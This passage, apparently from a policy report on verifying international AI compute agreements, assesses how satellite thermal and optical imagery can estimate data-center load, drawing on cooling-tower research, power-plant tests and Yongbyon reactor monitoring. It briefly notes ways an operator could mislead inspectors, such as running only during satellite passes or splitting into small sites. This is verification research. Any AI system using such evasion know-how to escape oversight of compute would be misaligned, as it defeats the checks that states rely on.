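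Measurements at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear weapons complex in South Carolina, show the same effect. *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015) gives temperatures for a tower there in the second half of 2005. With the fan running, the water cooled by 3.6 K on average, and the air left 1.2 K cooler than it entered. With the fan off, the water cooled by only 1.3 K, but the air left 7.3 K warmer. If the water flow was the same in both cases, the tower shed less than half as much heat with the fan off, though its exhaust was much hotter. Some of the difference was probably seasonal, because the fan-off readings began only in late September.

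A site with cooling towers could run at high load on a hot, dry evening and hardly show in a thermal image. Cold weather improves the contrast, but the towers' vapor often condenses into a white plume. A thick plume blocks infrared, so the sensor measures the top of the plume instead of the tower. The best images come from nights that are cold but dry enough for the plume to be thin.

### How much one pixel warms

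One pixel of Landsat's thermal sensor covers about 10,000 square metres. Suppose that cooling units fill a tenth of it and look 10 K warmer than everything else in the pixel. The sensor records something close to the average:

0.1 × 10 K + 0.9 × 0 K = 1 K

The same 1,000 square metres of cooling units would look very different to other sensors.

| Sensor | Width of a pixel | Rise in brightness temperature |
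|---|---|---|
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | 10 K, across about 80 pixels |
| ECOSTRESS | 70 m | 2 K |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 1 K |
| VIIRS | 375 m | 0.07 K |

These figures assume that the units lie entirely within one coarse pixel. If they sit where four Landsat pixels meet, each pixel may warm by only a quarter of a kelvin. SatVu's chief executive, Anthony Baker, told The National that his company can see a vehicle, while Landsat can see a building.

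A rise of 1 K is smaller than most published errors for satellite surface temperatures. Hydrosat claims an error of less than 2 K but does not describe the tests behind the claim. Even if the claim is right, an inspector could not tell from a single Hydrosat reading whether the site was 1 K warmer than it should have been.

The comparison slightly understates what the coarse sensors can detect, because the inspector can compare pixels within one image. Neighboring pixels share the same air and sensor, so comparing them cancels most of the absolute error, and Landsat's random noise is only about a tenth of a kelvin. Differences in material remain, and a wrong emissivity for one of two neighboring roofs could easily produce a false difference of 1.5 K. Comparing the same pixel before and after the servers started avoids most of this error, provided that a similar building nearby shows how much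 of the change came from the weather.

In a 2025 poster for HAQAST, a NASA program on health and air quality, Friedland and Holloway of the University of Wisconsin–Madison examined the QTS Atlanta 1 data center using Landsat 8 images from January to June 2022. The building was visibly warmer than its surroundings, which they took as a sign of the excess heat it was giving off. But Landsat's daytime images are from mid-morning, when the sun has been heating the roof for hours, and the poster doesn't compare the building with a warehouse of the same size. Friedland and Holloway present the work as exploratory and don't estimate load.

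### The "data heat island" study

A much larger study in 2026 raised the same problem. Da Costa reports in *Scientists Find That Vast Data Centers Are Creating Dangerous Heat Islands* that a team led by Andrea Marinoni of the University of Cambridge examined 20 years of satellite temperatures around more than 6,000 data centers. The team found that the surrounding land was 2 K warmer on average and up to 9 K warmer in extreme cases, with effects reaching as far as 10 kilometres. It linked the warming to the data centers rather than to urban growth. The study had not been peer reviewed, and Ralph Hintemann of the Borderstep Institute, a German research group, doubted that the effect was as large as reported.

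A rough calculation supports his doubts. A surface that is 2 K warmer radiates about 12 watts more per square metre. Keeping the 314 square kilometres within 10 kilometres of a site 2 K warmer would therefore take about 3.8 GW, before counting the heat that wind carries away. That is several times the load of the largest data centers. The same warming within one kilometre would take about 38 MW, which many sites exceed. Waste heat could therefore explain some warming beside the buildings, but not an average of 2 K out to 10 kilometres. Da Costa also reports that the warmest zones were about 4 kilometres away, which would be odd if the heat came from the data centers.

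Construction is a more likely cause of much of the warming. Plants cool the ground by releasing water, and replacing a field with roofs and asphalt removes that cooling, whether the new building is a data center or a warehouse. Data centers also tend to go up in places that are growing for other reasons, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of nearby roads, substations and housing.

A better test would compare night temperatures at a finished building in the months before its servers start with those afterward. The roof and asphalt are the same in both periods, so a lasting change would be better evidence of heat from the servers. Until someone does this for many sites, an inspector shouldn't treat warm land around a data center as evidence of load.

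### Why temperature need not follow load

The heat that an air-cooled unit sheds is the product of the mass of air passing through it per second, the heat capacity of air, and the rise in the air's temperature. Suppose the cooling units look 10 K warmer than the roof in a sharp image from one night and 5 K warmer in an image from another. The inspector can conclude that the load was twice as high on the first night only if the airflow was the same on both nights, and operators usually change it.

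| Load | Airflow | Rise in air temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 8,300 kg/s | 12 K |
| 50 MW, fans at half speed | 4,150 kg/s | 12 K |
| 50 MW, fans at full speed | 8,300 kg/s | 6 K |

The site would look about the same at 50 MW with slower fans as it would at 100 MW. Operators have a good reason to slow the fans, because fan power falls roughly with the cube of speed. A fan at half speed uses about an eighth of the power.

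Counting the warm units may be more informative than measuring how warm they are. Suppose a site has 100 air-cooled units of 1 MW each and 40 of them are warm. The site was probably shedding no more than 40 MW of heat at that moment, and possibly much less, since some operators spread the work across many units at low speed. If no unit can run below a quarter of its capacity, the 40 warm units imply a load between 10 and 40 MW.

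Whether an analyst can count the warm units depends on the image's resolution. A chiller might be 2.4 metres wide and stand a metre or two from the next one, so in an image with 3.5-metre pixels the units in a row blur together. An analyst could tell which rows were warm but not which units. Cooling-tower cells are easier to tell apart because they are often about 10 metres wide and cover eight pixels or so each.

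Counting only the fans that are turning, for example by the colored streaks that Epoch AI used at Horinger, can also be misleading. Aleman and Garrett write that the towers at sites suspected of making weapons often ran for long periods with their fans off and warm water still flowing through them. A lightly loaded data center could do the same in cool weather. A thermal image would be more likely to show this, because a tower with its fan off has warmer exhaust.

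Calibration makes temperature a more reliable guide to power. Herglotz and colleagues estimated the power of electronic components from thermal images with an average error of about 10 percent. They knew the materials on the circuit board, covered it with a box to give it surroundings of uniform temperature, and fitted their model to resistors of known power. An inspector has none of these advantages unless the operator supplies a few dated meter readings.

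### The cooling tower experiments

The most thorough research on estimating heat from thermal images began as a way to study suspected weapons plants. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, paid for much of it. Savannah River National Laboratory and the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) together studied cooling towers whose fans pull air through falling water.

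As RIT's *Remote Technology Sees Through Ice, Snow and Hot Air* explains, the temperatures of the water entering and leaving a cooling tower show how much heat the water picked up in the plant. Multiplying the difference by the water's flow rate and heat capacity gives the heat in megawatts. A satellite measures neither temperature directly. At best, it has a view down into the throat, the opening where the fan sits.

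Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues (2009), in *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers*, studied how much viewing the throat from above distorts its measured temperature. The fan blades reflect cold sky, the walls reflect each other, and the plume absorbs some of the radiation. They simulated these effects in three dimensions for many combinations of conditions and tabulated the results, so an analyst who knows the conditions can look up a correction. The corrections ranged from about 1 to 9 K. Montanaro later turned the table into a fast formula in his doctoral thesis.

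Aleman and Garrett describe the finished tool, which uses a table of 32,400 combinations. An analyst applies it in five steps.

1. Measure the apparent temperature of the throat, or of the whole top of the tower if the image is too coarse.
2. Correct it for the fan blades, the walls, the plume and the air.
3. Guess the temperature of the water entering the tower, and calculate from the weather how warm the exhaust should then be.
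4. Change the guess until the calculated exhaust matches the corrected image.
5. Multiply the drop in the water's temperature by the flow of water.

In their formula for one thermal camera, each reduction of 0.1 in the fan blades' emissivity makes the tower look about 1.1 K colder. A tower with bare metal blades could therefore look several degrees colder than one with painted blades at the same temperature.

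The laboratory tested the model for the third step against thermometers in two towers that it could run with fans on or off. The error below is the root-mean-square error, a typical size for the difference between the calculated and measured drop.

| Tower and fan | Average drop in water temperature | Error | Error as a share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-Area, fan on | 3.2 K | 0.75 K | 24% |
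| H-Area, fan on | 3.6 K | 0.91 K | 26% |
| H-Area, fan off | 1.3 K | 0.85 K | 65% |
| F-Area, fan off | 0.8 K | 0.72 K | 89% |

Averaging many readings removes much, but not all, of the error. At F-Area with the fan on, the average calculated temperature drop was 3.17 K and the average measured drop was 3.18 K. At H-Area, the calculated average was about 16 percent too low, and the new version of the tool did worse there than the old one.

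Satellite estimates would also have larger errors than these, because the tests used measured water and air temperatures and so left out the mistakes that come from reading a thermal image. An outsider would have to estimate the flow of water too. For Google's Omaha building, the permit's figure comes to about 9,100 kilograms a second. At that flow, each kelvin of error in the water's temperature drop changes the heat estimate by 38 MW. An error of 0.75 K would put the estimate off by about 29 MW at a plant that can shed about 212 MW. This is good enough to tell a full load from a light one, but not to tell 100 MW from 120.

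The wall around the tower's fan hides the throat from any satellite more than about 45 degrees from overhead. The analyst must then rely on the deck and the wall alone, which Aleman and Garrett consider much less certain. The Omaha fans are 5.5 metres across, so each would fill about two of HotSat-2's pixels even from directly above.

The laboratory planned to check results against a real satellite. Garrett, Kurzeja and colleagues chose 13 sites in the United States, including cooling lakes and towers, where ground teams would take measurements for the Multispectral Thermal Imager, a government research satellite. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* reports related work at a nuclear power plant in Georgia. As one reactor's power fell during a shutdown, thermal images showed its plume cooling by about the amount that the energy balance predicted. This is encouraging evidence that a change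 in load is visible, but a large reactor sheds about 2,000 MW of heat, far more than a data center hall, and has much bigger towers.

### Vapor plumes in optical images

A tower's vapor plume also appears in ordinary photographs, which are more plentiful and sharper than thermal images. The plume forms when warm, saturated air leaves the tower and mixes with colder air that can't hold all the vapor. More heat makes a larger plume in the same weather, so Savannah River National Laboratory has tried to estimate heat from plume size alone.

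*Multi-Modal Machine Learning to Predict the Energy Discharge Levels* (Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont, 2024) reports results from a gas power plant in the southeastern United States with a row of 12 cooling tower cells. Eight cameras around the tower photographed the plumes, and software combined the views to measure the volume of 289 of them. A physical model then calculated the heat needed to produce a plume of each size in that day's weather.

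On average, the model was within about 5 percent of the plant's output. It was poor for single plumes, with errors of up to 118 percent, and its estimates explained only about 36 percent of the variation in output. The weather was one suspected cause. The plumes ranged from about 6,000 to 1.45 million cubic metres, a factor of almost 250, while the plant usually sheds between 400 and 700 MW. Most of the range in plume size must have come from the weather and the number of fans running, not the load.

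Sobecki and colleagues then trained a neural network on the same 289 cases, and its estimates explained more than 95 percent of the variation. This result is of limited use to an inspector because the network's inputs included operating data from the plant, and an operator willing to share those data could probably share the meter readings too.

Averaging more than 50 plumes brought the physical model's error below 5 percent, but few archives hold 50 plumes from one site in one quarter. A satellite also captures each plume from one direction instead of eight. Even with three camera angles, most of the Vogtle study's volume estimates were 20 to 30 percent larger than the simulated volumes, and one was twice as large.

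A visible plume is better evidence that a cooling tower was running than of how heavily it was loaded. If some towers at a site have plumes and identical ones beside them don't, as at Horinger in March 2026, the ones without plumes were probably idle or lightly loaded. In warm, dry weather, even running towers may have no visible plume, so the lack of one isn't evidence that a tower was idle.

### The Rockdale image

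On December 16, 2025, SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres. According to the company, the image shows distinct heat signatures from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and clearly shows which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. An inspector would want this sort of image of a disputed data center.

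SatVu described the image as a view of near-real-time activity and gave no capture date. But the image came from HotSat-1, which operated only until December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, so the image was at least about two years old when SatVu released it. An inspector could try to find the exact date in the 2023 archive that UP42 sells. Without a date, the image can't support a claim about any particular quarter.

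SatVu did not name the mine. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms has a mine in Rockdale and gives its power consumption as 700 MW. That figure did not come from the image, and it is probably the site's capacity rather than its load when the satellite passed. SatVu did not publish its own load estimate or any meter readings that would let others make and check one.

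The image is still good evidence that some parts of the site were warm and others were not, but the reason is harder to establish. The cool parts may have been unfinished or broken, or the owner may have switched them off for a few hours, as Texas miners often do when electricity is expensive.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (January 2026) used the same image to promote a service for investors. SatVu says that thermal images can reveal when a data center starts running, often days or weeks before the owner announces it, and that this monitoring works in any weather. The first claim is plausible for a large site, since its cooling units would go from cold to warm. The second is wrong, because cloud blocks the infrared that thermal satellites detect. SatVu also suggests that a campus that runs hotter than its peers is less efficient, but it may be busier.

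HotSat-2 has been working since spring 2026, but none of the images SatVu has released from it so far shows a data center. The first three were of a refinery in Cuba, the Jamnagar site in India and a gas plant in Australia. Payload (2026) says the Australian image, taken at night, showed the plant working around the clock, but a single image can only show that it was working at that moment. SlashGear also mentions an image of Sasol Secunda, a fuel and chemical complex in South Africa.

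None of these images shows whether a data center's power use in megawatts can be estimated from its heat. In a simple test, SatVu could photograph a few sites on different nights and compare the images with the operators' meter readings for the same minutes. Ideally, the sites would include one with cooling towers and one with air-cooled chillers. If the readings covered both busy and quiet nights, the comparison would also show whether counting warm units works better than measuring their temperature.

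## From single images to a claim about a whole period

Suppose a state has declared a data center idle for 90 days. The two Landsat satellites pass over the site in daytime about 11 times in that period. Clouds leave six clear images, all of which show the site running. If the inspector can read them without error, they refute the declaration. Under an agreement that limits total computing, the inspector also needs to know how much of the quarter the site ran for, and six images leave almost all of the quarter unobserved.

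### What six images can support

Let f be the share of the quarter during which the site ran. An image from a random moment catches the site running with probability f, and n such images all catch it running with probability fⁿ. If the site had run for half the quarter, the chance of six hot images out of six would be 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent, so the inspector can safely reject that possibility. Statisticians usually reject any value of f that would make the result less than 5 percent likely. The smallest value that survives satisfies fⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

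f = 0.05^(1/n)

| Clear images, all showing the site running | Lower bound on the share of time it ran | Days out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 33 |
| 5 | 55% | 49 |
| 6 | 61% | 55 |
| 12 | 78% | 70 |
| 30 | 90% | 81 |
| 59 | 95% | 86 |

With six images, the inspector can claim that the site ran for at least 55 of the 90 days, or 61 percent. If its load was 78 MW whenever it ran, it used at least 102 of a possible 168 gigawatt-hours. If one of the six images were cold, the lower bound would fall to 42 percent of the days.

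The probability that the site ran for at least 61 percent of the time depends partly on what the inspector believed before seeing the images, so the bound does not show that it is 95 percent. Commercial data centers normally run all year, so after six hot images an inspector could reasonably think that an ordinary one had run for nearly the whole quarter. The bound doesn't use such prior beliefs, which matters in a dispute between states because the accused state will reject them.

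### Why satellite passes are not random moments

The formula is valid if each image is an independent draw from the whole quarter. Real images fall short of this in several ways.

A data center that ran on Tuesday very probably ran on Wednesday, so two images a day apart provide little more evidence than one. Landsat can produce such pairs where its tracks overlap. Cloudy weather can also last for weeks, which bunches the clear dates together. If all six clear images come from the first 45 days, they support a claim that the data center ran on at least 61 percent of those days but no claim about the other 45, so the lower bound for the whole quarter falls to 30 percent.

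The time of day is a more serious problem, because all daytime Landsat images are taken at about 10 a.m. Six images showing a hot site support the claim that it was running on at least 61 percent of mornings. But a site that ran only from 8 a.m. to noon every day, or 17 percent of the time, would produce the same six images. An operator might keep those hours because electricity was cheap then, or to mislead anyone studying the images.

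Clear weather can also coincide with changes in a site's activity. In Texas, the hot, clear summer days that give good images are often the days when electricity gets expensive and bitcoin miners shut down.

An inspector who can assume that the site rarely stops and starts can draw a stronger conclusion than the formula allows. Suppose the six clear images, all showing the site running, come from days 4, 12, 28, 52, 60 and 84. The longest gaps between them are 24 days, so a single shutdown must have lasted less than 24 days, and the site must have run for more than 66 of the 90 days, or 73 percent. This reasoning fails if the site shut down many times, since it could have stopped in every gap. It is most convincing for a large commercial site, whose owner would lose a lot of money by switching it off repeatedly.

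### When images misread the load

An idle site can look hot, for example because the sun has warmed its roof. Let a be the share of images of an idle site that wrongly show it running. An image then looks hot with probability f + (1 − f)a. Setting this equal to 0.05^(1/n) and solving for f gives a lower bound that allows for false alarms:

f = (0.05^(1/n) − a) / (1 − a)

| Hot images out of the same number | No false alarms | 10% false alarms | 30% false alarms |
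|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61% | 56% | 44% |
| 12 | 78% | 75% | 68% |
| 30 | 90% | 89% | 86% |

False alarms in single images do only modest damage to a claim about a whole period, but only if each has its own cause. A dark roof that looks warm in one image will look warm in the next, and so will a hot factory in the same pixel. Thirty images that share a fault are no better evidence than one. The best protection is to have images of the finished building from before the servers arrived, because a permanent fault would appear in those too.

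Images can also miss a running site, for example when a cooling tower looks no warmer than the air on a summer day. If images miss a running site 10 percent of the time, a site that ran without a break would look hot in all 12 images only 28 percent of the time, so an inspector should expect some cold images and not count each one as a shutdown. If m is the miss rate and q is the share of images that look hot, the best estimate of f is (q − a) / (1 − a − m). If 9 of 12 images look hot and both error rates are 10 percent, the estimate is 81 percent, but the lower bound is only about 47 percent.

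The same distinction between shared and independent errors applies to megawatt estimates. If the errors in the Savannah River tests of cooling towers were independent, the average of six readings would be off by only about 10 percent. But averaging would not remove the shared error at one of the towers, no matter how many readings the inspector took.

### Combining several satellites

Images from other satellites add to the count and, more usefully, cover other hours. In 90 days, ECOSTRESS might give about 12 clear images at scattered times. With six from Landsat, that makes 18, and if the site looked hot in all of them, the lower bound would rise to 85 percent. ECOSTRESS helps only if the site is large enough to stand out in its 70-metre pixels. Two images taken within minutes of each other should count as one. If half of the images come from the day and half from the night, the formula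 holds for the pooled total even if the site's activity differed between day and night.

Readings from different satellites deserve different weights. Suppose a sharp night image catches 95 percent of running sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of idle ones, while a daytime Landsat image catches 50 percent and wrongly flags 10 percent. A reading's weight is the probability of getting it if the site was running, divided by the probability of getting it if the site was idle.

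| Reading | Sharp night image | Daytime Landsat image |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | 19 to 1 for running | 5 to 1 for running |
| Cold | 19 to 1 for idle | 1.8 to 1 for idle |

If a sharp image shows the site hot and a Landsat image from the same day shows it cold, the combined odds still favor running by more than 10 to 1, whereas counting each image as one vote would give a tie. This assumes that the site didn't change between the two images.

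Sharp optical images can also add dates. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, the directory entry for a site in Utah, cites colored streaks on the fans, along with cars at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are operational. An inspector can count the date of such an image among those when the site was on, but can't include the image in an average of the site's load.

### How many cold images rule out a run

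The opposite claim is that a site did not host a training run of a given length. If a running site always showed up as warm, one cold image during the suspected run would show that the run had stopped or never happened. In that case, the clear dates used above would have revealed any unbroken run of 24 days or more. If images sometimes fail to show that a site is running, the inspector needs several cold images from the run's dates.

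The middle column below gives the number of cold images needed to bring the chance that all of them are misses under 5 percent. The last column gives how long a run must be for the two Landsats to have a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once, if cloud spoils half of their passes.

| Share of images that miss a running site | Cold images needed during the run | Run that two Landsats would catch |
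|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 35 days |
| 10% | 2 | 40 days |
| 30% | 3 | 56 days |
| 50% | 5 | 83 days |
| 80% | 14 | More than 7 months |

At a miss rate of 50 percent, the free daytime images could be just enough to rule out a run that lasted the whole quarter. If a site is too small to show up reliably in Landsat images, cold readings rule out almost nothing.

Runs split into short sessions are harder to exclude. If the images were taken at random times and always detected activity when the site was running, six cold images would be consistent with the site having run for up to 39 percent of the quarter, 12 images with 22 percent and 30 images with 10 percent. If images missed the activity half the time, those limits would double. Huawei's Horinger campus could perform at most about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a quarter, and 39 percent of that is 5 × 10^26. Outside estimates put the training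 of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so six cold images of a site the size of Horinger would be compatible with a training run many times larger than GPT-4's.

### Tests at power plants

All of these calculations depend on error rates, which can be found only by comparing the imagery with metered output. Power plants are well suited to this comparison because plants in the United States, Europe and Australia report their generation at least hourly. The usual measure is the capacity factor, a plant's output as a share of its maximum possible output.

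In 2018 Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the finances of fossil fuels, published an early test, *Nowhere to Hide*. It used machine learning on commercial and public satellite images of coal plants to estimate their capacity factors, and reported an average precision of 91 percent for American plants and 92 percent for European ones. Those results apply to plants grouped by area, so errors at individual plants could cancel out. Carbon Tracker found that accuracy depended strongly on the number of usable images, the cooling technology and plant size. It then applied the method to China, which had more than 1,000 operating coal plants and little reliable data on their use. The claim in the title of its press release, *40% of China’s coal power stations are losing money*, therefore rests partly on estimates that nobody could check in the same way.

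The nonprofit WattTime and its partners first asked the simpler question of whether a single image shows that a plant is on. In *Towards Tracking the Emissions of Every Power Plant on the Planet*, Couture, O'Connor and colleagues (2020) paired Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8 images from 2013 to 2020 with the plants' reported output. They tested coal plants with a capacity above 500 MW, 127 with cooling towers and 36 with once-through cooling, which discharges warm water into a river, lake or sea. The scores below are mean average precision, on which always guessing "on" earns 0.5 and a perfect model earns 1.

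| Cooling | Best score, Sentinel-2 | Best score, Landsat 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Once-through | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The models did only slightly better than guessing on once-through plants, which had no vapor plume and could be judged only by a little smoke and the heat in the water. Couture and colleagues point out that their training data also included far fewer of these plants. At plants with cooling towers, the models often classified a running plant as "off" in hot or dry weather because the plume was invisible. Towers with fans were particularly difficult because their plumes disperse quickly.

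A larger 2024 study, *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes*, added PlanetScope images and left out towers with fans. It used only natural-draft towers, which are tall and curved, and smokestacks that emit wet exhaust. One set of models estimated the capacity factor from each image, and a second set combined those estimates into 30-day averages. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in capacity factor for plants with natural-draft towers. An error of 0.20 at a 1,000 MW plant is 200 MW.

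| Estimate | Plants | Error | Error from assuming an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Sentinel-2 or PlanetScope image | 74 | 0.20–0.22 | 0.34 |
| 30 days, plants like those used for training | 73 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 30 days, smaller plants and other countries | 104 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

In every row, the models were tested on plants they had not seen in training. The images clearly contained information about output, but averaging them reduced the error less than it would have if the errors were independent. For one group of plants, the study had a mean of 836 observations per plant over four years, or about 17 a month. With independent errors, averaging 17 images would cut an error of 0.20 to about 0.05, but the actual monthly error was three times that. Most of the remaining error must have come from factors common to all of a plant's images from that month, such as the weather, the shape of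 the tower or the time of day.

The study notes that all three satellites pass in mid-morning, so its models learned how mid-morning activity predicts monthly output, mostly at American and European plants. They could be wrong in countries where plants follow a different daily pattern. The models also tended to give middling estimates for plants running near full capacity, and the study concludes that they are reliable for telling low use from high use. The error in the annual average was 0.14 at fifty plants in India that were not used for training, about the same as for American plants, and 0.24 in Türkiye.

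Climate TRACE, the coalition behind this work, publishes emissions estimates for individual plants around the world. An inspector should be careful about treating them as observations. Climate TRACE says it blends the image-based estimates with average capacity factors for the region and fuel, and uses the average alone for plants without a suitable tower or stack. This is sensible for adding up a country's emissions, but in a dispute about a particular facility, the average shows only what similar facilities do.

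Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 global emissions datasets in *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* and found that 15 check their accuracy mainly by comparison with other datasets rather than with measurements. If two datasets draw on the same reported figures, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Another method measures carbon dioxide in exhaust directly, by how it absorbs sunlight. *Quantifying Global Power Plant Carbon Dioxide Emissions With Imaging Spectroscopy* compared estimates from airborne and satellite sensors with simultaneous measurements at 17 American coal and gas plants, and the two agreed to within 21 percent on average. Data centers that run on gas turbines, as in Memphis and Southaven, produce this exhaust, while those on grid power do not.

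### Yongbyon: reading a reactor from its heat

The Yongbyon nuclear complex in North Korea is the closest published parallel to an inspector's problem, because outsiders have spent years using archived thermal images to judge whether its buildings were operating. Its older reactor, known as the 5 MWe reactor after its electrical output, gives off very roughly 20 to 25 MW of heat at full power, about as much as a modest data center. A newer light-water reactor has a nominal heat output of 100 MW. The site also has a Radiochemical Laboratory, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and a centrifuge plant that enriches uranium.

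*Checks and Balances* (2016), from 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, examined thermal images from January 2015 to August 2016. In spring 2016 the laboratory was much warmer than its surroundings and much warmer than a year earlier, which supported reports of a plutonium campaign based on optical images. 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Facility* (2017) used Landsat 7 images from September 2016 to June 2017, though cloud made some of them unusable. It judged that the 5 MWe reactor had been off or running at a low level, except in December and January.

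The International Atomic Energy Agency disagreed in part. Its August 2017 report described signs that the reactor was operating, including steam and an outflow of cooling water. Both accounts could be right if the reactor ran at low power, but the thermal images may have missed its operation.

Later comparisons had better results. The think-tank project Beyond Parallel studied Landsat 7 and 8 images from March and April 2021 and found strong indications that the reactors were off. The agency reported that August that it had seen no sign of the 5 MWe reactor operating between December 2018 and early July 2021, but had seen signs since. In the autumn, Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Yongbyon* combined one image each from ASTER, Landsat 7 and Landsat 8, dated September 12, October 23 and November 16. All three showed warm cooling water, and the project concluded that the reactor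 was operating. By the formula above, three hot images alone would support only the claim that the reactor ran for at least 37 percent of the period. The conclusion is still reasonable, because reactors usually run for months at a time.

The most systematic test is Beyond Parallel's three-part 2024 series, *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*. It compared 29 Landsat 8 and 9 images from January 2022 to March 2024, roughly one a month, with evidence about operations from UN sanctions experts, optical images and interviews. Analysts converted each image to surface temperatures, then rescaled them so that winter and summer images were comparable.

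For the two reactors, Beyond Parallel lists eight months with strong heat while at least one was running and seven with only weak heat. Some operating months may show no heat at all. In February 2023, for example, Landsat detected none, although an optical image from three days earlier showed the reactor discharging water. Landsat gave a clear signal in about half of the operating months, so a 50 percent miss rate may be a fair first guess for a data center with a similar heat output.

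Beyond Parallel also found no strong heat at a time when the reactors were off, and concludes that it would be reasonable to infer operation from a strong signal. That is plausible, but the series describes only three interruptions, and three correct readings out of three are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 63 percent. The date of one interruption is uncertain. The text puts it in April 2022, but the article it cites is from April 2023. April 2022 is also on the list of strong signals, so if that date is correct, the month might count as a false alarm.

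Some of the disagreements may come from errors in the comparison data. A source that reports a mid-month interruption does not show whether the reactor was off on the 13th. Reactors also take hours or days to build up enough heat for Landsat to detect. In winter, low river levels expose rocks that warm in the sun and can look like a reactor discharge, as they probably did on January 11, 2022.

Beyond Parallel had less success at the laboratory and the centrifuge plant, where heat matched reported activity only some of the time. The surrounding valley and heat-absorbing roofs complicated the readings. The centrifuge plant matters because, like a data center, it turns electricity into heat indoors, though it probably uses far less electricity.

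Beyond Parallel has also gone back to old images after a political event, as a treaty inspector would have to do. It compared Landsat images from the months before the June 2018 Singapore summit, where North Korea committed to work toward denuclearization, with open-source reports that the reactor and the centrifuge plant had been operating.

More recent images show how a single reading of a building can mislead. *North Korea installs thermal cladding at Yongbyon reactor to block satellite heat*, by Daily NK, a news outlet that covers North Korea, describes a Landsat 9 image from November 3 in which the reactor building looked cooler than its surroundings while water near its discharge point was warm. The outlet presumes that a new outer structure is blocking the heat. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* reports a similar mismatch in winter, when the reactor looked colder than normal while snow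 and ice melted along the riverbank. Anyone measuring only the building would have recorded the reactor as off both times.

These comparisons are all weaker than the power-plant tests. The International Atomic Energy Agency has had no inspectors at Yongbyon since 2009, so it also relies heavily on satellite images. *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025) reports that the lack of water discharge in images fits the agency's statement that the light-water reactor had probably been shut down since early August, but the two conclusions may rest on much the same evidence. The UN panel has not operated since 2024, when Russia vetoed its renewal.

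### What carries over to data centers

A steady load should make sampling easier at data centers than at power plants. Many power plants raise and lower their output with demand, so a mid-morning image is weak evidence of their output at night. A 10 a.m. image of a data center in the middle of a long training run is much more typical of the other 23 hours. Because data-center cooling units warm and cool within minutes, an image of them shows activity at that moment more accurately than an image of a reactor does, but it gives less information about the day before.

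Steady heat does not always mean steady work. *Dynamic Stability Assessment of Grid-Connected Data Centers Powered by Small Modular Reactors* (2026) models a data center whose servers draw half of their peak power when idle, which it calls typical of the largest operators. In that model, servers at 10 percent utilisation still draw 55 percent of peak power. The idle figure comes from work on ordinary processors, and AI chips usually idle at a smaller share of their peak. Even so, an inspector should say whether "running" means switched on or above a stated load, since the same images may support only the first.

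Most of the other differences make data centers harder to monitor than power plants. The power-plant models were trained on coal plants of at least 500 MW, which shed more heat than almost any single data center building. They relied on vapor plumes, which air-cooled chillers don't produce, and the 2024 study avoided the fan-driven towers that data centers normally use. For plants with wet exhaust, the study also discarded every image taken at 32°C or above because the plume would not be visible. That rule would remove most summer images of Ajman.

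The biggest difference from power plants is that data centers have no reported output to learn from. Models that simulate cooling over time have the same problem. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (2026) notes that time-stamped measurements of the electricity AI data centers use for cooling are rarely public. It relies on data from Marconi100, an Italian supercomputer that drew only about 1.5 MW, far too little for Landsat to detect. *How accurate is our data center forecasting*, by SynMax, a company that sells satellite-based energy data, makes a similar point about construction dates. American power plants file monthly reports with the government, and data centers have no equivalent.

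No published study appears to have compared archived imagery with a data center's metered load. The closest thing is a check on whether a building is operating. SynMax's *Beyond the visual* describes a campus in Red Oak, Texas, with seven planned units of 52 MW each. A market database listed one unit as under construction and due to start on February 28, 2026, but thermal drone imagery showed it operating on January 21. The imagery corrects the database but does not show whether the unit was drawing 5 MW or 50 MW.

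The HotSat-1 image of the Rockdale bitcoin mine could provide a rough first test. If the mine is Riot's and researchers can date the image, they could compare the number of warm buildings with Riot's published production for that month. But monthly production is a crude substitute for metered power use, and one image would test only one reading. Testing the sampling argument would require a few dozen dated images of the same site and the operator's hourly load for the whole period.

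## How operations can be masked or dispersed

The operators in the examples so far made little effort to hide from satellites, but a state breaking an AI agreement would have good reason to. It could keep inspectors from finding the site, or make images of a known site misleading. Both are easier with a smaller site.

### The size at which a data center stops standing out

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can mostly detect an undeclared data center of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, if nobody is trying to hide it, and that detection gets much harder below that size.

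Cooling equipment makes larger data centers harder to disguise. A 10 MW data center fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A 1 MW site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning condensers outside.

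| H100-equivalents | Load | Equipment visible from above | Warming of one Landsat pixel | Time to perform 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many towers or a very large chiller plant | 2 K | 14 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Towers or a large chiller plant | 0.2 K | 6 days |
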